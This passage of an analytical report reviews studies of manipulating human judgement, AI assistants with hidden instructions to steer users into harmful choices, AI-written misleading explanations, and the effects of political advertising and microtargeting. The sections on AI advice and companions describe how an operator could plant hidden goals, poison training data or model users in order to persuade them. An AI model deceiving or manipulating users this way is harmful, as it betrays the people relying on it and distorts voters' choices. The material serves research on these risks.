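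Another experiment seemed to show that people and machines see these images in much the same way. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the names a machine had given to some odd-looking images. With two names to choose from, people picked the machine's answer 74% of the time. With 48 names, 88% of participants did better than chance. However, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that matching the machine on two images out of 48 was enough to count as better than chance. Average agreement in the 48-name test was only about 10%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. When Dujmović and colleagues offered people four names that all suited an obvious feature of the image, such as an orange curve, agreement was 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

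In most of these tests, participants guessed what mistake a machine had made rather than making it themselves. Zhou and Firestone compare this to noticing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A voter could see such a resemblance in an image without coming to believe anything false.

### Better models of the eye

The effect on people may be small partly because researchers designed their pictures with the wrong networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compares standard networks with "robustified" ones, trained to resist adversarial examples. Small alterations designed with standard networks barely changed people's judgements, but alterations in the same size range designed with robustified networks strongly changed what people reported seeing and could push them towards a category chosen in advance. If the choice of network does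 help explain the small effect, altered pictures can influence people far more than the 52% result suggests.

Robust networks are still poor models of human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people what they saw. On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted individual people's answers about as well as a coin toss (48.6 to 51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants predicted those answers 85 to 87% of the time.

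That is a harsh test, because the researchers searched for images on which at least one network had to be wrong. Seventeen other robust networks, which they had not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time. A network can also be useful to an attacker if it matches human vision only at the points he wants to exploit. Attacks on perception will therefore probably get stronger as models of the eye improve, but an attacker can't learn from an image-recognition network how to make people like a candidate.

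### Steering choices with rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, also attacked a model first and then tried the attack on people, but their attack was aimed at learning. In their main task, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they had earned nothing. Before each choice, an attacking program secretly set which squares would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't make the target pay more often.

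The researchers first built a stand-in for a human player. They trained a small neural network on records of 484 people who had played without this attacker, so that it could predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The network kept a running summary of the choices and rewards so far and used it to estimate the probability that the person would pick each square.

They then froze this simulated player and trained the attacking program against it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The program's score rose whenever the simulated player chose the target. Training ran for at least 100,000 rounds, which would have been impractical with live participants.

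Finally, the researchers tried the program on 157 people recruited online. The simulated player now tracked each person's choices and rewards instead of making its own choices, and the program used the player's running summary to predict what that person was likely to do next. People chose the target about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares carry the same number of rewards. The attack was less effective on people than on the simulated player, which had chosen the target 76.4% of the time.

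In simulations, the program rewarded the target often at the start, until the player had settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so that they went unseen. Some players tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the program placed one of the other square's rewards on that next turn. If a player began choosing the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often.

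This weakness differs from the one in the picture experiments. The participants perceived the evidence correctly and drew a sensible conclusion from it, but somebody had rigged which evidence they saw. Selective reporting can mislead a careful voter in the same way.

Two details limit the result. The 50% figure is what one would naively expect from equal rewards, and was not measured in a comparison group that played against an unrigged schedule. The attack also depended on a good model of the victim. When a program that had learned to exploit a simple textbook learning rule played against the simulated human, the target's share was only 58.1%.

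In another task, people were told to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The attacker could change only the order of the shapes and received no feedback on people's responses. The 139 participants who faced the attacker made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The increase is modest, but it shows that a fixed plan can do some harm without feedback from the victim.

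The remaining task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give some of them to the attacking program. The researchers tripled this amount, and the program decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to gain people's trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, narrowed the gap, so the method can also serve good ends.

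Attacks like these may leave traces. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, modelled behaviour in the two-squares and key-pressing tasks with a network of only four units, small enough to inspect. It examined a player's resting preference, the point where their preference would settle if a choice kept going unrewarded. Under attack in the two-squares task, this flipped from −0.24 to +1.11. If those figures are log-odds, the chance of choosing a given square rose from about 44% to 75%. People's resting preferences before the attack predicted fairly well who would be susceptible (r = −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had started close to indifferent.

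They propose that auditors fit such a model to each user's records and flag anyone whose preferences drift outside the normal range. This would suit an app that gives users rewards throughout the day, but it would be much harder to apply to politics, where people make few recordable choices and a preference may shift simply because of the news.

### Advice from an AI with a hidden aim

Many people already ask an AI what to do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant, and rated them again. Some got an assistant that tried to help them, while others got one with secret instructions to push a harmful option.

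In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 62% of cases with the manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful one, 28% in its results section and 36% in its abstract.

A third version of the assistant also had a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. It was no better at producing harmful choices than the manipulative assistant without the list. In the financial scenarios, it also made more participants suspicious, with 28.9% mentioning signs of a hidden motive without being prompted, against 13.2% for the assistant without the list. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who dealt with either manipulative assistant found it helpful. Preventing an AI from using crude tactics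 would therefore do little to stop an operator who gives it a hidden goal.

The gap between the groups probably overstates the effect of manipulation. The comparison assistant gave good advice, so people in the manipulated groups also missed out on help. A group that decided without any assistant would have separated the two effects. Participants also made hypothetical decisions, with nothing to lose, about products they had no history with.

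*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied a narrower attack, in which an AI gives a wrong answer and a convincing explanation for it. In the study, 205 people each saw 40 exam-style questions with the AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. When people said they were relying mainly on the explanation, which was about 65% of the time, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). The most effective explanations sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse.

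People had some protection against wrong answers when the questions were easy, but none when they were hard. The results also varied a great deal by subject. In biology and medicine, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). In politics and history, trust fell from 5.00 for right answers to 3.71 for wrong ones. People who relied on their own knowledge were also harder to fool, and their trust fell from 5.76 to 4.47. This is mildly reassuring about elections, although people may remember the correct answer to a history exam question, but they can't recall what a tariff will do to prices next year.

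Fan and colleagues measured trust, not decisions, and every answer came with an explanation. Their experiment therefore can't show how many people would have believed the wrong answers without one.

### From the laboratory to the ballot

The attacker in the two-squares task had advantages that no political campaign has. It controlled all the feedback, received every response immediately, and had many attempts to influence each person. Its victims also had no reason to care which square they chose.

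Voters do care about their choice, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter. The attack raised people's chance of choosing the target from 50% to about 70%, which multiplied the odds by about 2.3. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attack on a voter could multiply the odds by the same amount. An undecided voter's chance of choosing the attacker's candidate would rise from 50% to 70%. A loyal supporter of the other side, with a 5% chance of defecting, would go to about 11%. With an effect the size of the smallest picture alterations, which moved people from 50% to 52%, that loyal voter would go from 5% to 5.4%. Real loyalty may be stronger than this, because partisans argue back, while people in the experiment had no loyalty to a square on a screen.

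Rival sources of information are probably just as important. The attack worked by hiding evidence, and nobody could tell the participants that the other square carried as many rewards as the target. Hiding evidence is difficult in an election, because the other candidate's campaign and journalists are paid to reveal what the first campaign leaves out, and voters also hear from relatives who disagree with them.

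Extra time protects people against some attacks but not others. It removed most of the effect of the pictures people had seen for a fraction of a second. It would not have helped anyone in the two-squares task, because more turns would only have supplied more rigged evidence. A voter who gets information from one slanted source for months is in a similar position.

An AI companion or assistant in daily use would weaken some of these protections, most of all the attacker's lack of feedback. A campaign that posts an advert learns little about how any one reader reacted. A companion receives each reply and can ask follow-ups, so it could keep a running estimate of what its user thinks, much as the simulated player did for the attacking program. It would also have hundreds of opportunities to persuade, where a canvasser has one. People may also tell a companion how they plan to vote, even though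 the ballot is secret.

The company behind an assistant also has records similar to the 484 players', on a far larger scale, because it can see which replies were followed by a change in what users said. It could use these records to build a simulated user and practise persuading it. It is uncertain whether this would work for political opinions, which are much more complicated than a preference between two squares. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary behaviour may predict badly once an attacker pushes people into situations absent from its training data.

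An assistant would gain control over what people hear only if they let it replace their other sources. Few US adults say they used a chatbot that way for the 2026 election, so for now most voters still hear from rivals. Partisan loyalty would weaken least as a protection against persuasion. A companion could learn where its user's loyalty is weak, perhaps on a single issue, and target that, but learning that someone is a committed partisan doesn't make them easier to convert. Experiments in which chatbots discuss real candidates with voters test this more directly than any of the tasks above.

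Daily use also gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after one answer that a participant had distrusted, and nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. Part of that decline must occur because only very suspicious people distrust ten answers in a row. But trust was high after runs of right answers, which suggests that an attacker should make the assistant answer correctly nearly all the time. The program in the investment game also earned people's trust before exploiting it, although it started cutting its repayments before the last round. An election has a known date, so an operator who cares about only one vote could accept losing users' trust the day after.

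A foreign state would first have to control what the assistant says. Fan and colleagues list several ways to do this, including hidden instructions, corrupted training data, and software that rewrites answers before they reach the user. The company that runs the assistant could discover any of these. A state that can give orders to the company doesn't face that risk.

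## How much political advertising changes votes and turnout

Laboratory attacks give only limited evidence of what would happen in an election. Researchers have tested political advertising more directly by randomly assigning who sees real adverts during real elections. Most of these experiments find effects too small to distinguish from zero. A 2026 study of adverts that discouraged people from voting in 2016 reports a larger effect, but those adverts were not randomly assigned.

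### Taking the adverts away

For six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta replaced every political advert in the feeds of some randomly chosen users with other adverts. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. On Facebook, 8,736 people lost all their political adverts and 19,462 kept their normal feed. Participants knew that the study might change what they saw, but not that it concerned adverts. Meta paid for the research, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

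For a further 8,708 Facebook users, the experiment removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using their own data. Campaigns do this by uploading lists of names, showing adverts to people who have visited their websites, or asking Facebook to find users who resemble people they already know about. Critics worry most about this kind of targeting, which accounted for 62% of the political adverts that the Facebook control group saw. Removing these adverts cut the average user's political adverts from 23 a week to 10, and those from the presidential campaigns from 4.7 to about 0.5.

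Neither kind of removal had a detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes that Allcott and colleagues had chosen in advance, after they allowed for the number of outcomes tested. These included political knowledge, hostility between the parties, belief that the election was legitimate, opinion of Donald Trump, turnout and vote choice. They also found no sign that the adverts worked differently on undecided voters, on Black and Hispanic voters, or on supporters of either party.

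One apparent exception was that Trump's margin over Joe Biden rose by 2.7 points among users who lost only the list-targeted adverts. This result would have been statistically significant if it had been the only one tested and, if taken literally, would mean that the targeted adverts had been helping Biden. Allcott and colleagues think, with good reason, that it was probably chance. Removing all political adverts, including the targeted ones, had no such effect. The shift also came mainly from users who would have seen few adverts anyway, and opinions of Trump did not shift with it.

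Of the presidential adverts that the Facebook control group saw, 46% were meant to raise money and only 26% to persuade voters. Democrats mainly saw Democratic adverts, Republicans mainly saw Republican ones, and undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had made up their minds. The experiment is therefore a good test of the effect of the adverts that campaigns bought in 2020, but a weaker test of how much an advert could sway an undecided voter.

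### What "no detectable effect" leaves open

When an experiment finds no clear effect, its 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that the data can't exclude. Allcott and colleagues measured the change in a party's margin among its own supporters, so one voter who switches sides counts as two net votes. Seeing all political adverts rather than none gained a party 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042.

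To turn this into a return on money, the researchers estimated how much the campaigns had spent on each person. After subtracting adverts for the other side, the average user had seen about $1.39 worth of presidential adverts for their own party. The most favourable result that the data allow is therefore

0.042 ÷ $1.39 ≈ 0.030 net votes per dollar, or 30 per $1,000.

The central estimate is about 14 per $1,000, while the economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti estimated that television adverts yield about six. So Facebook adverts might have been anything from worthless to several times better value than television. The upper limit also depends on which adverts count as presidential. A narrower definition lowers the figure for campaign spending per person, which raises the limit to 77.

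The evidence on turnout is also less precise than the headline result implies. Allcott and colleagues write that their survey data rule out effects above "0.0069 percentage points", but they measured turnout on a scale from 0 to 1, so the real limit is about 0.7pp. Official voting records for the Facebook users gave a wider interval, from a fall of 3.2pp to a rise of 1.3pp. Those records alone can't rule out that political adverts stopped one or two people in every hundred from voting.

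The participants may not have been typical either. Meta showed the invitation to 14.6 million Facebook users, and Allcott and colleagues report that 75,276 of them, about one in 200, completed the first survey. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble all Facebook users on characteristics such as race, party and education, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone agree to join a study. People who lost their Facebook adverts could also still see political adverts on television.

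### Eight months of adverts in five battleground states

Campaign professionals have long complained that field experiments test too little advertising. One pollster compared them to giving someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this complaint by testing a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

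Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on online adverts against Trump and for Biden in the eight months before the 2020 election. It aimed them at voters in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin whom its models placed near the political centre and who seemed to know or follow little about politics. Before the campaign began, it set aside a random group of voters who would get no adverts from it. Researchers compared about 1.7 million targeted voters with about 288,000 who had been set aside. Targeted voters whom Facebook could identify saw an average of 754 adverts each.

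On average the campaign changed turnout by −0.06pp, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4pp among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3pp among people who leaned towards Trump. The fall is no larger than its margin of uncertainty, but the 0.7pp difference between the groups narrowly passes the conventional test for statistical significance (P = 0.036). The researchers chose to divide voters this way after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout, so the evidence is a little weaker than the P value implies.

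Even if the effects are real, the votes were expensive. If Acronym had targeted 100,000 Biden leaners and 100,000 Trump leaners, 400 more Biden leaners and 300 fewer Trump leaners would have voted, which is worth at most 700 net votes. Facebook could match about 60% of the targets, and Acronym spent $4.46 on each of those, or about $535,000 in this example. That comes to at least $760 per net vote, compared with about $170 for television by Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate.

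This sum leaves out anyone who changed sides, because the researchers knew who had voted but not for whom. If the adverts had turned a thousand Trump voters into Biden voters, turnout would have stayed the same. The experiment therefore does not show that $8.9 million of adverts changed no votes. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects five slips in the paper, including a misprint that gave Acronym an audience of about two trillion voters, but none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

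### Counting votes by neighbourhood

Ballots are secret, but officials publish the count for each precinct, so researchers can measure votes directly if they assign adverts to places instead of people. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind in Florida before the 2018 midterms. A Democratic-leaning group spent $60,000 showing adverts about gun control on Facebook and Instagram in about half of 210 ZIP codes, chosen at random. One advert showed teachers wearing pistols, and the other showed a pupil texting his mother while a gunman was in his school.

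The adverts reduced the Democratic share of the vote by an estimated 0.04 percentage points. The standard error was 0.85 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.6. This experiment alone rules out an effect large enough to cause a landslide, but not one that would decide a close race.

Coppock and colleagues therefore combined their result with three earlier experiments on digital adverts, none of which had found a statistically significant effect either. Together the four suggest a gain of about 0.7 percentage points, give or take 0.4. At that rate, the Florida adverts would have cost under $9 per vote, which is cheap. But more than half the weight in the combined figure comes from the most precise of the four, an experiment on Christian Democratic adverts in Berlin's 2016 state election. A German state election is a poor guide to a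 contest between two American parties, and the Florida experiment, which studied such a contest, found an effect of almost exactly zero.

### The adverts that discouraged voting in 2016

None of these campaigns aimed mainly to stop people voting. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examines adverts that did. For about six weeks before the 2016 election, some 13,500 volunteers ran software that recorded the adverts they saw. This gave the researchers a direct record of who saw which advert without help from Facebook, which earlier studies of the 2016 election had lacked. They then obtained official records of which participants had voted.

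The researchers classified 59,771 adverts as voter suppression, all from sponsors who had not reported their campaigning to the authorities. Some of the adverts called for a boycott of the election, and others gave false instructions about how to vote. But the category also included adverts promoting third-party candidates and adverts attacking the candidate whom the viewer was likely to support. Both kinds are common in ordinary campaigns. Some of the sponsors turned out to be Russian, but the main results don't separate their adverts from the rest.

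The adverts went disproportionately to non-white people in majority non-white counties in battleground states. That pattern remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and party. It is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the adverts' effects.

To estimate the effect on turnout, Kim and colleagues weighted the people who had not seen such adverts so that, as a group, they matched those who had on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. Turnout was 65.89% among people who saw the adverts and 67.75% in the weighted comparison group, a statistically significant gap of 1.86pp (P = 0.006). When they compared only people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap grew to 5.7pp, though this method leaves out everyone without an exact match.

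Advertisers choose their audience, which is a problem for any such comparison. Kim and colleagues argue that people can't choose to see an advert as they can choose to follow an account, but matching can still miss the characteristic the advertiser used to choose them. Two neighbours might be the same age, race, income and party, and both have voted in the past. One has recently been reading posts that say neither candidate deserves a vote, so a system that targets people by their interests shows her the advert. If she then stays at home, the study counts this as an effect of the advert, even if she had already decided not to vote.

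Kim and colleagues checked for this problem by running a similar analysis on turnout in 2012, which adverts from 2016 could not have affected, and report that their results passed the test. They also calculated that a hidden difference between the groups would have to be implausibly strong to explain the gap.

In a more troubling check, Kim and colleagues split the comparison group into people who had seen other political adverts and people who had seen none. The exposed group's turnout did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from that of either group. People who saw other political adverts voted more often, so part of the gap may come from their high turnout rather than from low turnout among people who saw the suppression adverts. Other political adverts may raise turnout, or campaigns may simply aim them at likely voters. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, people who had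 voted in 2016 saw more political adverts than people who had not.

The press brief by Kim and colleagues equates the study's average effect with 4.7 million fewer votes. This widely quoted figure is misleading. It is about 1.9% of all American adults, so it assumes that every adult saw the adverts, but the effect is the difference between people who saw them and people who did not.

The other figure is a turnout gap of 14.2pp between non-white people who saw the adverts, in mostly non-white counties of battleground states, and white people who did not see them, in mostly white counties of other states. This comparison mixes any effect of the adverts with differences of race and place, and turnout among white and non-white Americans differed by about 12pp anyway. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, describes the gap as a drop within the targeted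 group. The paper does estimate a fall of 17.3pp for that group, but it warns that some of its subgroup estimates are imprecise. A fall of that size would also be surprisingly large for online adverts, about 40 times the largest change in turnout that Acronym's eight months of advertising produced on either side.

The student newspaper The Badger Herald quotes Kim calling the study "a smoking gun that closes and ends the discussion", but the paper itself says that claims about cause and effect require caution. Kim was also one of the researchers on the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because they concern different adverts and the official records from 2020 don't rule out a 1.9pp fall in turnout. The main turnout and vote results are below. I rounded the intervals for Florida and 2016.

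| Adverts | Random assignment? | Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All political adverts on Facebook, six weeks, 2020 | Yes | Own party's net votes per 100 people | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| The same adverts | Yes | Turnout in official records | −0.9pp | −3.2 to +1.3 |
| Acronym's campaign, eight months, 2020 | Yes | Turnout | −0.06pp | −0.30 to +0.17 |
| Gun-control adverts, Florida, 2018 | Yes | Democratic share of the vote | −0.04pp | −1.7 to +1.6 |
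| Adverts discouraging voting, 2016 | No | Turnout | −1.86pp | −3.2 to −0.5 |

### Why most adverts change so little

The obvious explanation is that people ignore adverts. In Florida, about ten viewers skipped for every one who watched to the end. Facebook users clicked on Acronym's promoted news stories only 1% of the times the stories appeared.

But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because face-to-face conversations do little better. The 49 field experiments that Kalla and Broockman analysed include nine studies of their own with Working America, in which canvassers gave some voters a political message at the door and others an unrelated one. The researchers then surveyed only people who had come to the door, so they knew the voters had received the message. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on vote choice was still about zero.

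Rival campaigning is another possible explanation, since voters who have heard both sides have less to learn from one more message. But the primaries and referendums where Kalla and Broockman did find effects were nearly all hard-fought, so competition by itself evidently doesn't stop persuasion. Most voters in their canvassing studies had also received no other persuasive visit, so they were not simply tired of canvassers. Primaries and referendums lack a party label, which makes party loyalty the best explanation of the three, although the other two probably contribute.

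### Where adverts could matter more

If party labels protect voters against persuasion, voters are more vulnerable in elections where labels don't help them choose. These include primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and referendums, which have no candidates. A foreign state would then get more influence for its money by helping an obscure candidate win a nomination than by helping a nominee win the general election.

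Campaigns that contacted voters long before a general election and measured the result immediately gained about 3pp on average, excluding one set of noisy results. The other side had often not yet begun to campaign, so this is the closest available test of persuasion without an opponent. In both experiments that checked whether the effect lasted, it had faded. An attacker would therefore benefit only if something irreversible happened before then, such as early voting, a nomination or a candidate's withdrawal. There is a hint of this in the results of Acronym's campaign, where an unplanned comparison found a 1.0pp difference between Biden and Trump leaners in early voting but no such difference in voting on election day.

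Persuasion near election day is possible in unusual cases. Kalla and Broockman say it can happen when a candidate holds very unpopular positions and an opponent works hard to find voters who would care but don't yet know. In one such experiment, the campaign first surveyed individual voters to find the persuadable ones. Most people don't answer such surveys, so the method can't reach a whole electorate. But a foreign intelligence service that stole a genuine and damaging secret would have something new to tell voters.

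Adverts may also do more where the press covers politics less. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with an experiment in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, which used Facebook adverts about incumbents' performance. Those adverts moved an estimated 23 votes per 1,000 times they appeared, against about 0.4 in the US presidential election. The Mexican estimate is very imprecise and could be zero, but one would expect a larger effect where voters have few other ways to judge a mayor.

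### From open campaigns to covert ones

Foreign operators usually have smaller budgets than the campaigns in these experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues put Russia's spending on Facebook adverts in 2016 at $150,000, about one-sixtieth of Acronym's budget, and consider it implausible that this changed turnout enough to decide the election. The Facebook experiment supports their conclusion. At the upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000, $150,000 would buy 4,500 net votes, and at the narrower definition's limit of 77 it would buy fewer than 12,000. Even if all of those votes had been in the three deciding states, they would not have overcome the combined margin of about 80,000.

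That calculation assumes that covert adverts work no better than open ones. They might work better, because readers who think a message comes from their own community have less reason to discount it. But Acronym's adverts also relied on sources that readers trusted, since they often promoted stories from established news outlets, and their effects were still small. Domestic campaigns also have better data. They can upload lists of registered voters and past donors, which a foreign operator would have to buy or steal.

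Covert operators also don't depend on adverts. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, found that political and commercial networks of accounts with false identities reached at least 37 million Facebook users. The advert experiment would not have removed ordinary posts from such accounts, so it didn't measure the effect of those posts. But removing an average of 132 political adverts per person in the last six weeks of the campaign made no visible difference to vote choice, which gives some reason to doubt that unpaid posts with similar messages would have changed it much in that period.

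The experiments are least informative about lies concerning the voting process, because nobody can ethically test them on real voters. In 2016 a Florida man posing as the Clinton campaign told people to "Avoid the line. Vote from home", and a court later convicted him. Party loyalty, the best protection against ordinary adverts, doesn't help here, because a committed Clinton supporter who believed the message would lose her vote without changing her mind. Kim and colleagues counted deceptive adverts of this kind together with boycotts, third-party promotion and attacks on candidates, so their average doesn't measure how many people such lies kept from voting.

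## Whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive

AI can write a different message for every reader, but the largest experiments on such messages have found that they persuade people little or no better than a good message written for everyone. Campaigns can also use data to choose who sees an advert, since one that leaves most voters unmoved might still persuade the few it suits. In a 2020 experiment on this kind of targeting, Meta removed list-targeted adverts from some Facebook feeds, and nothing detectable changed.

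### Three practices called targeting

People use the word "targeting" for three practices, which need different data.

A campaign can choose whom to reach and send them all the same message. It needs some idea of who might respond and a way to find those people, such as a voter list or an interest that Facebook lets advertisers select.

A campaign can also choose which of several finished messages each group sees. To do this, it has to know which group each person belongs to and how well each message works in each group. The second is harder to find out, because the campaign has to show every message to enough people from every group and measure what changed.

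A campaign can also write a new message for one person. To do this, it needs details about that person and a writer, human or AI, who can use them to work out which argument will appeal. In practice the campaign has to send the message untested, because only one person will receive it.

### Cambridge Analytica and the appeal to personality

In 2016 Alexander Nix, chief executive of the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, promoted its supposed success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), the firm inferred hidden traits such as personality from people's online behaviour, then wrote messages to suit those traits. It worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations. A British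 parliamentary committee concluded that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was "more invasive than obviously false information", but this is not evidence that the targeting worked. Simchon and colleagues think that the firm most likely exaggerated its claims and that its real effect is hard to establish.

Software can infer someone's personality from their online behaviour. Simchon and colleagues cite a study in which software given 300 of a person's Facebook Likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. It is less clear that knowing someone's personality helps to persuade them.

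In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether adverts for consumer products worked better when tailored to personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted users by their Likes, using a database that linked Likes to scores on a personality questionnaire. For example, introverts tended to like "Stargate" and extraverts "Making People Laugh". In the largest of three campaigns, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million people, with some adverts written for extraverts and others for introverts. Users whose advert matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those whose advert didn't.

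The whole campaign produced only 390 purchases. About 15 in every 100,000 people bought something after a matching advert, and about 10 in every 100,000 after a mismatched one. Matching did not affect how many people clicked.

Facebook also did not randomise who saw which advert. Its software tends to show an advert to the members of an audience it predicts will respond. If, among introverts, it happened to show the quieter advert mainly to regular online shoppers, they would have bought more whatever the advert looked like. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but they could not adjust for all the information the software used.

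Even with perfect randomisation, that campaign could not have shown how much tailoring adds to a good general advert. It compared adverts that fitted the audience with adverts written for the opposite personality, so the difference in results combines the benefit of a good fit with the harm of a bad one. Another of the campaigns, for a mobile game, compared an advert written for introverts with the company's standard advert. The tailored advert raised the share of people who installed the game from 0.32% to 0.37%. It might simply have been a better advert, although Matz and colleagues report evidence that this doesn't fully explain the result.

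Simchon and colleagues tested the idea in politics. In their first two studies, 440 and 804 people in the UK rated how persuasive ten real political adverts from Facebook were, from 1 to 5. Software had scored each advert for its likely appeal to people who are high in openness to experience, meaning that they prefer novelty to convention. People gave lower ratings to adverts that fitted their own openness less well. The researchers then had two AI models rewrite adverts for readers with high or low openness. The effect of fit was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the original adverts, and it was not quite statistically significant for those by the older GPT-3.

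Simchon and colleagues calculate that adverts with a perfect fit would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than adverts with a typical fit. But they count someone as persuaded once the person's rating of the advert passes the middle of the scale, and such ratings are a poor guide to changes of mind. The researchers defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions (r = 0.41), but that correlation leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. A follow-up by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, also relies on ratings. It found that personality-matched adverts kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about them.

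### Choosing between adverts that people have already tested

The best evidence that targeting can work comes from a study that did not use personality profiles. Ben Tappin and colleagues ran it in 2022 and published it in 2023, and MIT News' *Study* describes the design. More than 23,000 people took part. Each watched one of many video adverts about either a US immigration bill or universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or, in the control group, read basic information about one of these policies. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict from the results which advert would work best on each kind of person.

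In a further round, more than 5,000 new participants saw the advert that the model had picked for them, a randomly chosen advert, or the one that had performed best overall. When the model used one characteristic, such as party, its choices were about 70% more effective than the best single advert. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. An attacker copying this method would therefore need very little personal data, so restricting access to detailed profiles might not prevent such targeting.

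The advantage varied a great deal between the two policies. Another experiment simulated a campaign that could raise different issues with different people. Tappin and colleagues, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, found no evidence that targeting in this campaign was more persuasive than showing everyone a single well-tested advert. It was clearly more persuasive than sending out adverts with no testing or targeting.

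Rand, who also worked on this study, told MIT News that targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control", partly because political advertisers get much less reliable feedback than companies selling goods.

Surveys can fill part of that gap. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. The features that made an advert effective changed from one election to the next, so a foreign operator could not rely on old results and would have to run its own tests during the campaign, perhaps by posing as a market-research firm.

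### Messages written for one reader

AI can write messages on demand, so they no longer need to be prepared in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten details about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4, then the leading public model, immediately wrote a 200-word argument about one of four political issues. Some participants read an argument based on between one and nine of their real details, others read one based on false details or none, and a control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 to use the details to choose its arguments and tone, but never to mention them.

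On average, the tailored messages moved people by 4.83 percentage points, the untailored ones by 6.20, and the ones based on false details by 3.12. The difference between the tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published P value suggests that the effect of tailoring might have been anywhere from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.9. On two of the issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse than untailored ones. Tailored messages based on nine facts were no more persuasive than those based on one.

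Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes. If a model is told only that a reader is a Democrat, it may write for an average Democrat and put off a reader whose views on China are unusual. Alternatively, the strongest arguments on these issues may be persuasive to nearly everyone.

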